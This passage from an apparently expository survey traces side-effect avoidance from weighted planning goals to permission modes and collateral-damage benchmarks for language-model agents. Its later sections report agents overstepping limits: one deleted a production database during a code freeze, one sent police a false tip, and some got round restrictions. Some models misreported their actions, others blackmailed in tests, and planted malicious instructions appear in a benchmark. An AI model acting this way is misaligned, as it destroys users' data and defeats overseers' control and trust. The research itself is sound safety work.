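Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from "overseers", such as small language models that each assess a proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between the scores of that action and those of a cautious baseline action. Nobody has to tune λ in advance, because it adjusts after every step:

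λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η controls the speed of adjustment. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α if the baseline action is always harmless, the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it and the system observes the harm correctly.

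In a text adventure with ethical choices, a target of 10 per cent led to violations at 10.9 per cent of steps, compared with 21.5 per cent without the penalty. The average game score fell from 54 to 49. Performance fell more sharply in a test with 300 programming tasks, where some of the proposed solutions contained planted flaws. With a target of 5 per cent, exactly 5 per cent of the chosen solutions were flawed, but the system solved only 14.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29 per cent without the penalty and 12 per cent when it always chose the cautious baseline.

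This spares the user from guessing the weight λ, and someone who can't choose λ may well know what failure rate is tolerable. The user still has to supply the overseers, the baseline and a way to recognize harm. In the text adventure, a language model counted the violations, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. A disk-cleaning program could stay within its 5 per cent limit and still delete the thesis. Overman and Bayati note that controlling a long-run rate is a poor safeguard against very rare catastrophes.

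Other work uses the older methods mainly as a precedent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the concern about unrequested changes from relative reachability to agents built on language models, where researchers have mostly studied it by testing finished agents. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also cites relative reachability, but it relies on a record for each tool that declares how far the tool's effects can be reversed, rather than having agents calculate which states they can still reach. A program classifies a proposed action from that record and the action's details without using a language model, but creating and reviewing the records still takes judgement.

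## Planners that minimise the number of changed facts, 2006 to 2025

A learning agent that is penalised for change can still disturb things when the reward for its task outweighs the penalty. Classical planners gained a similar option in 2006, when the standard language for planning tasks began to allow goals that a plan could miss and take a penalty. Researchers later used such goals to penalise every changed fact. Every task that had a plan before still has one under these penalties, and the planner looks for the plan that changes the fewest facts. The result depends on which facts somebody has used to describe the world.

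### Goals that a plan may miss

The fifth International Planning Competition adopted PDDL3, a new version of the Planning Domain Definition Language, which competitions for planning programs use to set their tasks. The main additions in PDDL3 included soft goals. A plan should reach a soft goal if it can, but it is still valid if it doesn't. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives the example of a transport company that would like all its trucks to be clean and back at their starting places when the plan ends.

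The user gives each soft goal a weight, and a plan's penalty is the sum of the weights of the soft goals it misses. In Gerevini and Long's worked example, three soft goals have weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that misses the second and third has a penalty of 6, so it is better than one that misses the first and third, which has a penalty of 11.

Weld and Etzioni's restore constraints also ranked below the goal, but their planner could not compare one broken constraint with another. With weights, a planner can look for the set of constraints to break that has the lowest total penalty. PDDL3 also has conditions on the whole course of a plan, which can be strict or carry a penalty if broken. One of them can express the time limit on an open freezer by requiring that whenever the freezer is open, the robot shuts it within a given time.

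The penalty depends on how the user groups the soft goals. Gerevini and Long point out that violating a single soft goal that every tourist visits Paris counts once, however many tourists miss the trip. With a separate soft goal for each tourist, each absence counts. Similarly, under one soft goal that all files survive, a disk-cleaning program would be penalised for the first file it deleted but not for any others.

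### Turning soft goals into costs

Soft goals seemed to require new search methods, because the planner has to choose which ones to pursue and also find a cheap way of achieving them. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that a planner that only knows how to minimise the cost of its actions can do both. They rewrite the task as follows:

1. The planner reaches the compulsory goals with its ordinary actions. It then takes a free action called end, after which no ordinary action is available.
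2. For each soft goal p, the rewritten task has a new compulsory goal, which is that the planner has settled the account for p.
3. Two actions can settle it. The action collect(p) is free but requires p to be true. The action forgo(p) requires p to be false and costs as much as p is worth.

Suppose the program that has to uncompress a letter before printing it chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty. Each ordinary action adds 1, and forgoing the soft goal of having the letter compressed at the end adds 3. If the program uncompresses the letter, prints it and stops, the total is 2 for the actions plus 3 for the forgone goal, or 5. If it then compresses the letter again, the total is only 3, so it chooses this plan. If forgoing the soft goal added only 0.5, the program would leave the letter uncompressed, for a total of 2.5 rather than 3.

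In general, the utility u(π) of a plan π is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. The cost of the corresponding plan π′ in the rewritten task is

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ (value of each soft goal missed) = Σ (value of every soft goal) − u(π).

The sum of all the values is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest utility.

The rewriting also worked well in practice. On 180 problems from the 2008 competition, the best planner designed for soft goals solved 71, while an ordinary optimal planner solved 78 of the rewritten versions. Among planners that look for good plans without proving them optimal, an ordinary one found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best specialised planner.

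### From a ban to a charge

Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, applied this method to change. They compared side effects with the frame and qualification problems, since in all three a program has to fill in what nobody stated, in line with common sense. Solutions to the frame problem had often minimised something, as circumscription minimised abnormal changes. Klassen and McIlraith proposed using minimisation to choose a plan rather than to predict its effects.

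In their 2022 version, Klassen and colleagues make it a soft goal for every fact outside the goal to keep its original truth value. After reaching the goal, the planner has to check these facts one at a time, adding a penalty of 1 for each changed fact and nothing for an unchanged one. Ordinary actions add no penalty, so a plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

A blanket ban on changing the listed facts made every unfinished task unsolvable, but penalising changes to the same facts leaves every solvable task solvable. Any plan for the original task can be extended with the end action. Each listed fact has then either kept its truth value or changed it, so the planner can always apply either the free action or the one that costs 1, and complete the list. On the disk, all 48 successful outcomes remain available, though each adds to the plan's cost.

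Klassen and McIlraith distinguish necessary side effects, which every plan for a task has, from discretionary ones, which some plans avoid. The disk task has no necessary side effects, because for every fact except low, some plan leaves that fact unchanged. But every plan has at least one side effect, so the planner has to choose which side effects to cause.

A penalty applied only at the end of the plan misses temporary changes, as restore constraints did. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while shopping and locks it on returning. They suggest adding up the changes in every state the plan passes through, which would favour locking the door before the trip. This sum ignores how long each step takes, so it could depend on whether the model represents the trip to the shop as one action or twenty.

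### Changes that get in someone's way

The number of changed facts, in the words of Klassen and colleagues, "makes no attempt to distinguish side effects that are in any sense negative". They therefore defined two further kinds of side effect, which depend on what others can do after the planner has finished:

- A **goal side effect** occurs if another agent could have reached a certain goal before the plan, but can't reach it afterwards by any means.
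- A **policy side effect** occurs if another agent could have reached its goal by following a certain policy before the plan, but can't do so by following that policy afterwards.

The second definition covers cases where the other agent could still succeed if it acted differently. Suppose the colleague only wants a record of events and could start a new log after the planner deletes server.log. Then the deletion has no goal side effect, but it has a policy side effect if the colleague's program keeps trying to write to server.log.

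Both definitions take other agents' abilities into account, whereas the penalties for learning agents mostly protected the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can still reach the object but shorter agents can't.

To compare plans, somebody supplies a list of other agents' possible goals, with a weight for each. A plan's score is

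Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer reach goal G],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The lower the score, the better the plan. If each weight is the probability that agent i acts next and wants G, the best plan is the one least likely to block whoever comes next.

The planner calculates this score by simulating the other agents. Once it has reached its own goal, it saves a copy of the state and tries to achieve the first goal on the list using the actions of the agent who might want it. It then restores the saved state and tries the next goal. For each goal it gives up on, it adds that goal's weight to the score as a penalty.

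### The beaver, the raccoon and the painted floor

The main example, the Canadian wildlife domain, is a grid on which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it enters, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, but it would have to clean four to unblock them all.

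Klassen and colleagues tested this problem and nine others adapted from planning competitions. They also ran two enlarged copies of one problem. The table shows the four problems in which at least one plan blocked a goal on the list.

| Problem | Changed facts, ordinary plan | Changed facts, fewest changes | Blocked goals, ordinary plan | Blocked goals, fewest changes | Blocked goals, planner with the list |
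|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| floortile-a | 6 | 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| floortile-c | 5 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-c | 14 | 10 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Changing fewer facts helped in two cases, made no difference to the animals in the wildlife problem and did harm in floortile-a. In the wildlife problem, an oily cell adds the same amount to the count of changed facts whether or not an animal needs to cross it. In the floortile problems, robots paint patterns on a floor and cannot stand on painted tiles, so a plan can change very few facts and still cut another robot off. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes the floortile problems in more detail.

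The planner given the others' goals did at least as well as both alternatives in every problem. It had an advantage, because the score includes only goals on the list it received. Klassen and colleagues are cautious about the results because they depend so much on the details of each problem.

The list also took work to write. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, say that the possible goals in these examples were "manually constructed", and suggest that in real applications programs could learn such goals from data. Klassen and colleagues also warn that a robot protecting the goals on a list may disrupt its surroundings further and so block goals that are not on the list. If the list for the wildlife problem contained only the beaver's two goals, the truck could use all three cleanings to keep them within reach. It would get a perfect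 score of zero, but the raccoon would be unable to reach the fountain.

Even the full list doesn't determine what the truck should do. Klassen and McIlraith show one plan that keeps both of the beaver's goals possible but blocks the raccoon's, and another that keeps the tree and the fountain within reach but blocks the wood. With equal weights, both plans score 1, so someone has to decide whether the raccoon's only goal matters more than the beaver's second one.

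Avoiding side effects also took longer. Finding an ordinary plan for the wildlife problem took half a second, minimising changed facts took 20 seconds, and protecting the listed goals took 38. Klassen and colleagues then tripled the number of objects in storage-c by adding irrelevant duplicates. Planning time rose from 7 to 164 seconds for the planner that counted changes and from 16 to 54 for the one with the list of goals. The two used different search programs, so the comparison is rough, but the duplicates gave the first planner many more facts to check. Dennett's second robot also spent time on irrelevant facts, such as whether its plan would change the colour of the walls.

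### Fewer changes or a cheaper plan

Because Klassen and colleagues gave ordinary actions a cost of zero, their planner would take a hundred extra steps to restore a single fact. Pozanco and colleagues wanted to weigh the number of changed facts, which they call the plan's disruption, against the plan's cost.

In their example, a truck and a green package start at place C, and a blue package starts at B. The green package has to go to A and the blue one to C. The truck can fetch the blue package first, then take the green one to A and stay there. Or it can deliver the green package first and return to C with the blue one. Both plans take the same number of actions, but the first changes six facts and the second only four, because the truck ends up back where it started. This is convenient if C is the depot.

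Pozanco and colleagues count the changes that the goal requires, while Klassen and colleagues leave them out. The same plan has the fewest side effects under both definitions, because every plan has to make the same goal facts true. Under Klassen and colleagues' definition, the truck's two plans have four and two side effects, which is two fewer for each plan than under Pozanco and colleagues' definition.

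Pozanco and colleagues tried two ways of adding a penalty ω for each change. One, the lazy method, follows Keyder and Geffner and checks all the facts after the planner has reached the goal. It measures disruption exactly, but only at the end, so the planner may have to backtrack repeatedly.

The eager method builds the charge into the cost of each action:

c′(a) = c(a) + ω · (number of facts a adds that were false at the start + number it deletes that were true at the start).

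The eager method needs no extra actions or facts, but it can count a change that a later action reverses. In a small example with two actions, it gives a disruption of 5 when the true value is 3.

Because of this error, the eager method keeps the penalty ω for uncompressing a letter even if the printing program compresses it again after printing. Compressing it again only adds the cost of another action, so the untidy plan, which leaves the letter uncompressed, always has the lower total cost, however large ω is. The lazy method would choose the tidy plan once ω exceeded the cost of compressing the letter.

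Pozanco and colleagues compared the methods on 1,847 tasks from 66 domains, with a half-hour limit per task. The planner found an optimal plan for 948 of the original tasks. With ω = 1, it solved 893 under the eager method and 123 under the lazy one. With ω = 0.001, which makes disruption little more than a tie-breaker, the lazy method solved 138. On tasks that all the versions could solve, the lazy method often took between ten and a hundred thousand times as long as ordinary planning. The exact count is therefore practical mainly in small worlds, where a designer has the best chance of listing the harmful changes by hand.

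In most of the comparable tasks, the optimal plan that ignored disruption was no more disruptive than the one that took it into account. The lazy method found a less disruptive plan in 37 per cent of cases at the highest penalty, and the eager method in 18.5 per cent. These results may reflect the tasks more than planning in general, because competition tasks, as Klassen and colleagues point out, are written as if the goal specifies everything anyone wants. They give a planner little opportunity to break things the goal doesn't mention.

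Where plans did differ, the penalty for changing a fact clearly mattered. In one satellite task, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight facts. With the highest penalty, the lazy method found a plan that changed only three facts but had a cost of 12. Whether five fewer changes justify three more units of cost depends on which facts are involved, but Pozanco and colleagues treated all facts alike. They would like to let users indicate how important each fact is by assigning weights or providing examples of plans they like.

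### Three more facts about the disk

Under the tape rule, deleting old.tar, deleting server.log and compressing server.log each change two facts. A designer who notices the tie might conclude that the description leaves out too much and add a fact, running, which is true while the colleague's program is running. If deleting or compressing the log stops the program, both of those plans now change three facts, and deleting old.tar is the only plan that changes two.

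This is the right answer, and the designer didn't have to forbid anything or assign a weight. But the designer could also include other facts about the disk. The operating system might keep a search index of its files and a list of checksums, which are short codes for detecting damage. Suppose both leave out log files because these change constantly. The designer adds the fact that the index is up to date and the fact that the checksums match the disk. Deleting or compressing any file other than the log makes both facts false until the system rebuilds its records overnight.

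| Plan | Changes among the original ten facts | After adding the running program | After also adding the index and checksums |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete old.tar | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| delete server.log | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| compress server.log | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| copy thesis.tex to tape, then delete it | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| compress thesis.tex and old.tar | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The planner now chooses to interfere with the log. Both new facts are true and well defined, but nobody needs an index entry for a file that no longer exists. The designer could leave the two facts out or give them a weight close to zero, but would first have to decide that they matter less than the colleague's program.

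The number of changed facts can also differ when the total number of facts stays the same. Suppose the designer replaces taped(thesis.tex) with the fact single, which is true when the thesis is either on the disk or on tape, but not both. Whether the thesis is on tape can be worked out from single and whether it is on the disk, so the new description contains the same information as the old one.

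In the old description, without the tape rule, deleting the thesis outright changes two facts, exists(thesis.tex) and low, while copying it to tape first changes three. In the new description, deleting it outright changes three facts, because the thesis is no longer in exactly one place. Copying it first changes only two, because the thesis has moved from one place to another. The planner therefore now chooses to copy the thesis before deleting it, instead of destroying the author's only copy.

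*Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (2008) makes the general point, in a remark on logic, that the distance between two states is "NOT robust under re-definition of the language". If distance is the number of statements whose truth differs, and the statements are p and q, then a state in which both are true is one change away from a state in which only p is true and two changes away from one in which both are false. Fodor's fridgeons inflated the number of changes in a similar way, but "single" is an ordinary idea that a designer might well choose.

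Designers usually choose facts that make a task easy to state and solve. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes robots whose planning states record only conditions relevant to the task, so a book can lie in several positions and still have the same description. Pushing it from one of these positions to another would not count as a change.

*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) goes further, using a group of language-model agents to write planning tasks. One agent keeps the description of the starting state as short as possible by removing unused objects, dropping implied facts and merging interchangeable resources. This is sensible if the only aim is to solve the task, but in the disk example, an agent following these instructions might treat old.tar and server.log as interchangeable, or remove the colleague's program as an unused object because the goal doesn't mention it.

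### Models that programs learn from data

In their paper on planning models learned from data, Klassen and colleagues say that the person who sets the goal may not know which facts the model contains, or may misunderstand them. For instance, a model might have a fact called "small", and the user might not know how small an object has to be for it to apply. Users without training may also expect the planner to fill in the rest of a goal as another person would.

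A learned model with a large vocabulary also has an advantage, because it can represent side effects the user never thought of. If a model of the disk includes the colleague's program, a planner can predict that deleting server.log will stop that program, even though the user only asked for more space.

The same model could also contain the search index, the checksums, the time of the last backup and thousands of other facts. Klassen and colleagues suggest minimising the number of changed facts as the simplest way to use such a vocabulary, but they leave open what makes a side effect negative and how a planner should identify one. With more facts, the planner can detect more harm, but also more changes that nobody minds. Klassen and colleagues propose general-purpose collections of knowledge about human preferences and social norms, which a planner could use to fill in what people leave out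 of the goals they give it.

Klassen and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal in which the planner offers the user several very different plans. The user can then reject a plan because of an effect that the model doesn't represent, such as a colleague's annoyance. They note that people won't always have time to compare plans.

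## Agents built on language models, 2023 to 2026: permission lists and learned judgement

A planner that minimises changed facts can protect only what somebody has given it a symbol for. Agents built on language models have no fixed set of facts. The user types a request in ordinary words, and the model picks an action, such as a command to the operating system, reads the result and picks the next one. The model predicts what a command will do from its training rather than from a written list of preconditions and effects. That training included a great deal of text by people about files, databases and offices, and about what went wrong with them.

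The text used to train language models contains much of what earlier planners lacked. Luria had to enter by hand the concern that moving a file can replace another one, while a current model has been trained on many warnings about it. If a user asks it to clear the disk, it can check which programs have server.log open, although no designer supplied a fact called inuse(f). TidyBot used the same kind of knowledge to predict where a shirt belongs. Developers still restrict these agents with lists of permitted and forbidden actions.

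### Rules, prompts and a second model

*Permission modes*, a page in the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes several settings that determine when the agent has to ask its user for permission.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| manual | read files, and little else |
| plan | explore and write a plan, while edits normally wait for approval |
| accept edits | also edit files and run common file commands, including deletion, inside the working directory |
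| auto | most actions, once a second model has reviewed them |
| bypass permissions | almost everything |

Users can add rules that allow a kind of action, deny it or make the agent ask first. Deny rules apply in every mode, much as "nonexecutable" overrode "executable" in the planning language K. A company can also install its own checks, which can block an action, but actions they approve are still subject to the deny and ask rules.

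Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, so the model can't ignore them. Users can also write instructions in ordinary language, which, Anthropic explains, shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. "Leave alone anything a colleague is using" is easy to write as an instruction, but it works only if the model complies. Permission rules are binding but have to refer to things the program can recognise, such as a command or a folder.

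The short list's weakness is easy to see in these settings. In accept-edits mode, the agent may delete files in its working directory without a prompt. If old.tar and server.log are both there, the setting treats them alike, as the tape rule did. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a user tired of prompts describes allowing every shell command and web request except three commands, each of which would wipe the whole disk or the user's home folder. The user argues that any other mistake is recoverable, visible in the version history, or confined to a development machine. This may well be true of that machine, but on a machine where it isn't, the three rules would protect neither the thesis nor the log.

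Manual mode has the opposite weakness, because the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide on a software vendor's site, relays a finding by Anthropic's engineers that developers approve 93 per cent of these prompts without careful review. Most of the actions were presumably harmless, but a user who has stopped reading the prompts will approve harmful ones too.

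Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to avoid both problems. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks any that go beyond the request, reach unfamiliar systems or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. No list of commands could express the condition "beyond the request". Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions, though Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. This saves time, but unwanted changes often come from an agent guessing what an unclear request means.

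### Comparing the state before and after

Most tests of agents check only whether the goal holds at the end. AppWorld, which Trivedi, Khot and colleagues published in 2024, was an early exception. It places a coding agent in a simulated world of apps and people, then checks the state of the apps for both the requested result and unexpected modifications. An agent that completes its task but causes collateral damage therefore fails. This check works only if someone has specified which modifications to expect for each task.

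A test that doesn't check for unrequested changes can pass an agent that did damage. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an agent that had to create one problem record in a business system and created two. The test program looked for a matching record, found one and counted the task as done. The paper also reports a search of the logs for changes nobody had requested. The search covered tasks where the user asked only for information, so every change was unrequested and nobody had to write a list of exemptions. Agents using a command line made changes in 9 of 465 such runs, and agents using a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466. In the clearest case, the user wanted to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

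Once a task requires some change, the test's designers have to separate the permitted changes from the rest. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines the collateral damage of a run τ as

CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit).

W(τ) is the set of changes the agent made, A_explicit is the set the user authorised, and A_implicit is a small allowance for bookkeeping, which covers only marking a message as read while dealing with it. Any change in W(τ) that is in neither of the other two sets counts as damage. This is a blanket ban with exemptions, and it still allows at least one plan for every clear task because the researchers knew each task in advance and wrote its exemptions by hand, using 47 templates.

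In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint. The only authorised change is a reply to the client's email. Four of the eleven models also added a comment to a linked ticket in the company's own system. Many managers would welcome the comment, but the definition covers only whether the agent stayed within its authorisation, not whether anyone was worse off.

Across 2,211 runs, agents reached the goal 89.2 per cent of the time and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. Of the successful runs, 252 (12.8 per cent) included an unauthorised change, but 192 of those 252 came from 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous, for instance because two emails had the same subject. In these tasks the agent was supposed to ask before doing anything, and every run counted as successful because there were no goal conditions. In the clear tasks, only 4.1 per cent of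 successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate across all runs ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though both reached most of their goals.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested the obvious remedy of telling three models to stop and ask before any change that would reach someone outside the company or affect something the user hadn't named. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks, covering all 45 ambiguous tasks and 70 clear ones.

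| Model | Runs with unauthorised changes, of 115 | With the instruction to ask | Clear tasks completed, of 70 | With the instruction to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 6 | 65 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29 | 14 | 63 | 47 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 28 | 8 | 67 | 52 |

The instruction prevented at least half of the damage, but it also kept the agent from completing roughly a quarter of the clear tasks. That loss is smaller where somebody can answer the agent's question, which the test did not simulate. Work that people want done overnight still stalls until someone replies.

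A test can also list harms and permit the rest. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 716 tasks in realistic software projects and checks for harmful patterns specified for each task and for violations of general properties, such as destroying files or leaking secrets. Some tasks involve no attacker. In these, the agent can choose between a narrow repair and a drastic one, such as resetting an entire database, or it has to notice from a project file that the database is the one customers use. Even the best of 13 models committed harmful violations in more than 54 per cent of runs and completed at most 31.0 per cent safely. Other tasks hide malicious instructions in project files, so these figures mix carelessness with successful attacks. Because the researchers chose situations that contain a hazard, the rate doesn't show how often agents do harm in ordinary work.

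Whether a change counts as damage may depend on a decision that a reasonable person could dispute. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models access to nine database systems. In one task, which closely resembles the disk-cleaning example, disk usage is at 95 per cent and the user wants it reduced, "whatever is taking the most room". Another task lists five tables that an application needs and tells the agent to remove everything else. The database also held a backup copy of the orders table. This copy was not on the list, but the researchers treated it as protected. It was the only thing lost in 215 of the 392 runs with permanent losses under default settings. An agent that deleted it in the second task had followed its instructions exactly, though a careful administrator would probably have asked about a table called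 orders_backup.

One run without damage is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks and compared the whole database before and after each run. Each task has a specification that separates damage from legitimate change, and the comparison skips columns, such as timestamps, that change anyway. In one task, the agent should wait for an advisory board to approve a change. Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32. No model caused damage on every run of any task. During development, when a model sometimes caused damage on a task, a single run would have shown none 80 per cent of the time. One family of models made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused, so someone reading only its messages would have thought it had behaved well.

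### A harm nobody listed, and an order not followed

In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. As Kaya and colleagues recount, the agent deleted the application's production database and then told him the deletion could not be rolled back. But the platform's rollback restored the data.

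A longer list of prohibitions would not have helped him, because a freeze already forbids every change. Weld and Etzioni's planner, given such a constraint, would have rejected the deletion. A language model processes a prohibition as part of its input text and may still violate it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) contains examples of both failures. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. As in the vase example, the designers had written sensible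 prohibitions, and the model did harm in a way they had left out.

In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The designers had stated the right restriction, but the model broke it because it mispredicted what its action would do. A planner makes the same error when an action's description omits an effect. Other models in the report worked around restrictions when they couldn't finish a task as given. Those cases look less like mistaken prediction, and Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence.

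The failures need different remedies. Enforcing the existing list more strictly does not prevent a harm that nobody has listed. When an agent ignores a restriction, adding more written restrictions may not help either, but a read-only database account would have made the freeze effective. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accordingly describes separate tests for agents that circumvent restrictions and for agents that take destructive or other improper actions. The failures in the office tasks divide similarly. All the models had an instruction to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 192 runs they acted before asking, though some may not have noticed the ambiguity. In another 145 runs, the request was clear and the agent made a change that no instruction had mentioned.

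Enforcement outside the model works best against mistakes that its designers have in mind. Kaya and colleagues wrote 22 typical mistakes as scripts and ran them against a list of forbidden command patterns. Compared with the restricted accounts that database vendors recommend, the list did equally well in five of nine classes of mistake, better in three and worse in one. But they wrote the list alongside the mistakes, an advantage that designers don't have with future accidents. The restricted accounts mostly had to permit deleting individual rows, since ordinary work requires it. On four of the systems, agents with such accounts lost almost as many of the original rows as agents without restrictions. Between a third and a little over half of those losses came from an instruction that the researchers had planted in the data to test the agents.

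Backups did better, and they need no judgement about which rows matter. In the scripted tests on four systems, the vendors' minimum backup arrangements restored every protected row that was lost. Mechanisms beyond the agents' control also restored the Replit database and the data lost in two similar accidents in 2026. A designer who can restore everything can let the agent change a great deal and decide afterwards what to put back. But someone still has to notice the loss, and restoring a backup cannot retract a tip sent to the police. After these incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. While this blanket ban lasts, any evaluation that needs a real website has to wait.

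### The case for learned judgement

A defender of learned judgement can accept all this evidence, which concerns agents that make mistakes, and still hold that the dilemma is out of date. On this view, designers needed lists because their planners knew nothing about people. An employer doesn't give a new system administrator a list of files that colleagues care about. The administrator knows that people mind losing their work, looks for signs of who is using what, and asks when the signs are unclear. McCarthy made a similar point about frame axioms, that people don't recite them. A model that has learned as much as the administrator also doesn't need the list, even for harms that no designer thought of.

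Khurdi's results support this. The number of tasks on which a model ever caused damage fell from 7 of 20 for a model with eight billion parameters to 1 of 20 for the most capable one. The models also had different training and developers, so Khurdi doesn't claim that capability caused the decline. Still, nobody gave the better models a longer list for these tasks. Most of these studies used models that are no longer the strongest available, and later ones may do better.

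The opposing view is that people have supplied the specification, in the text a model learns from and in the feedback that trains it further. Developers didn't write it as a list, and nobody can read it through to check whether it covers log files. A recent episode supports this view. Earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. The people who wrote that text weren't giving instructions, but it still influenced what the models did. To correct the behaviour, Anthropic trained its models on documents about a constitution it had written for them and on stories about AI that behaves admirably, so people did have to say what mattered, in general terms and through examples.

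Defenders can reply that an administrator's upbringing is a specification in the same sense. If everything a person or program has learned counts as part of the specification, then saying that judgement depends on a specification is true but uninformative. The objection is more informative if it includes a prediction that judgement will fail on harms that the training text rarely mentions or describes misleadingly. The defenders predict that a model will recognise such harms anyway, by working out who would lose something and whether they would mind.

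A specification that nobody can read is also harder to correct. When the tape rule let the planner delete server.log, the designer could see why and add a condition. A developer who finds that a model has deleted a log can train it on more examples, but then has to run it many times to learn whether the training worked, because a single test will usually miss damage that occurs in one run out of six. The new training may also affect the model's behaviour in cases that nobody tests.

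### Evidence that would separate the two views

Researchers could train two copies of a model and remove from one copy's training all text and feedback about a single kind of harm, such as deleting files that a running program is using. Both copies would then clean the same disk many times. If the copy without that training left server.log alone as often as the other, it would have reached the right decision from more general knowledge, and the defenders would have a strong case. If it deleted the log much more often, the removed text and feedback had been working like an entry on a list. The experiment would be expensive, and removing every passing mention of a subject from a large body of text is hard.

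An easier test would use harms that no text describes. Researchers could invent an office with unusual practices, for example one where a colleague finds the current version of a contract by looking for the largest file in a folder. Compressing that file would mislead the colleague, though it would be harmless almost anywhere else. An agent could work this out from the office's correspondence, which would have to contain no warning about it. Some tasks in *SABER* come close, but their project files contain signs that the action is unsafe. The defenders' prediction would hold only if agents avoided invented harms about as often as familiar ones of similar difficulty.

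The evidence so far is mixed on whether learned judgement carries over to unfamiliar cases. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that examples of good behaviour worked better in training when they included the reasons for it, as one would expect if models can apply reasons to cases outside the examples. Later Claude models then got full marks on an evaluation, but it tests for a failure Anthropic already knew about. OpenAI says that how well its measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question, and it has found that some models respect warnings more often in actual use than in comparable tests.

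Neither experiment would help with the two disks that look alike, where the colleague needs only one of the logs. A model with good judgement would look for evidence of which disk is which or ask a person, who would have to answer.

People may also disagree about which changes are allowed. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three volunteers judged whether users had authorised each of 106 changes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and 72 of those majority judgements matched the researchers' own list. The other 28 had no majority for yes or no, so a model that had learned perfectly from the volunteers' judgements still could not use them to determine whether those changes were allowed.
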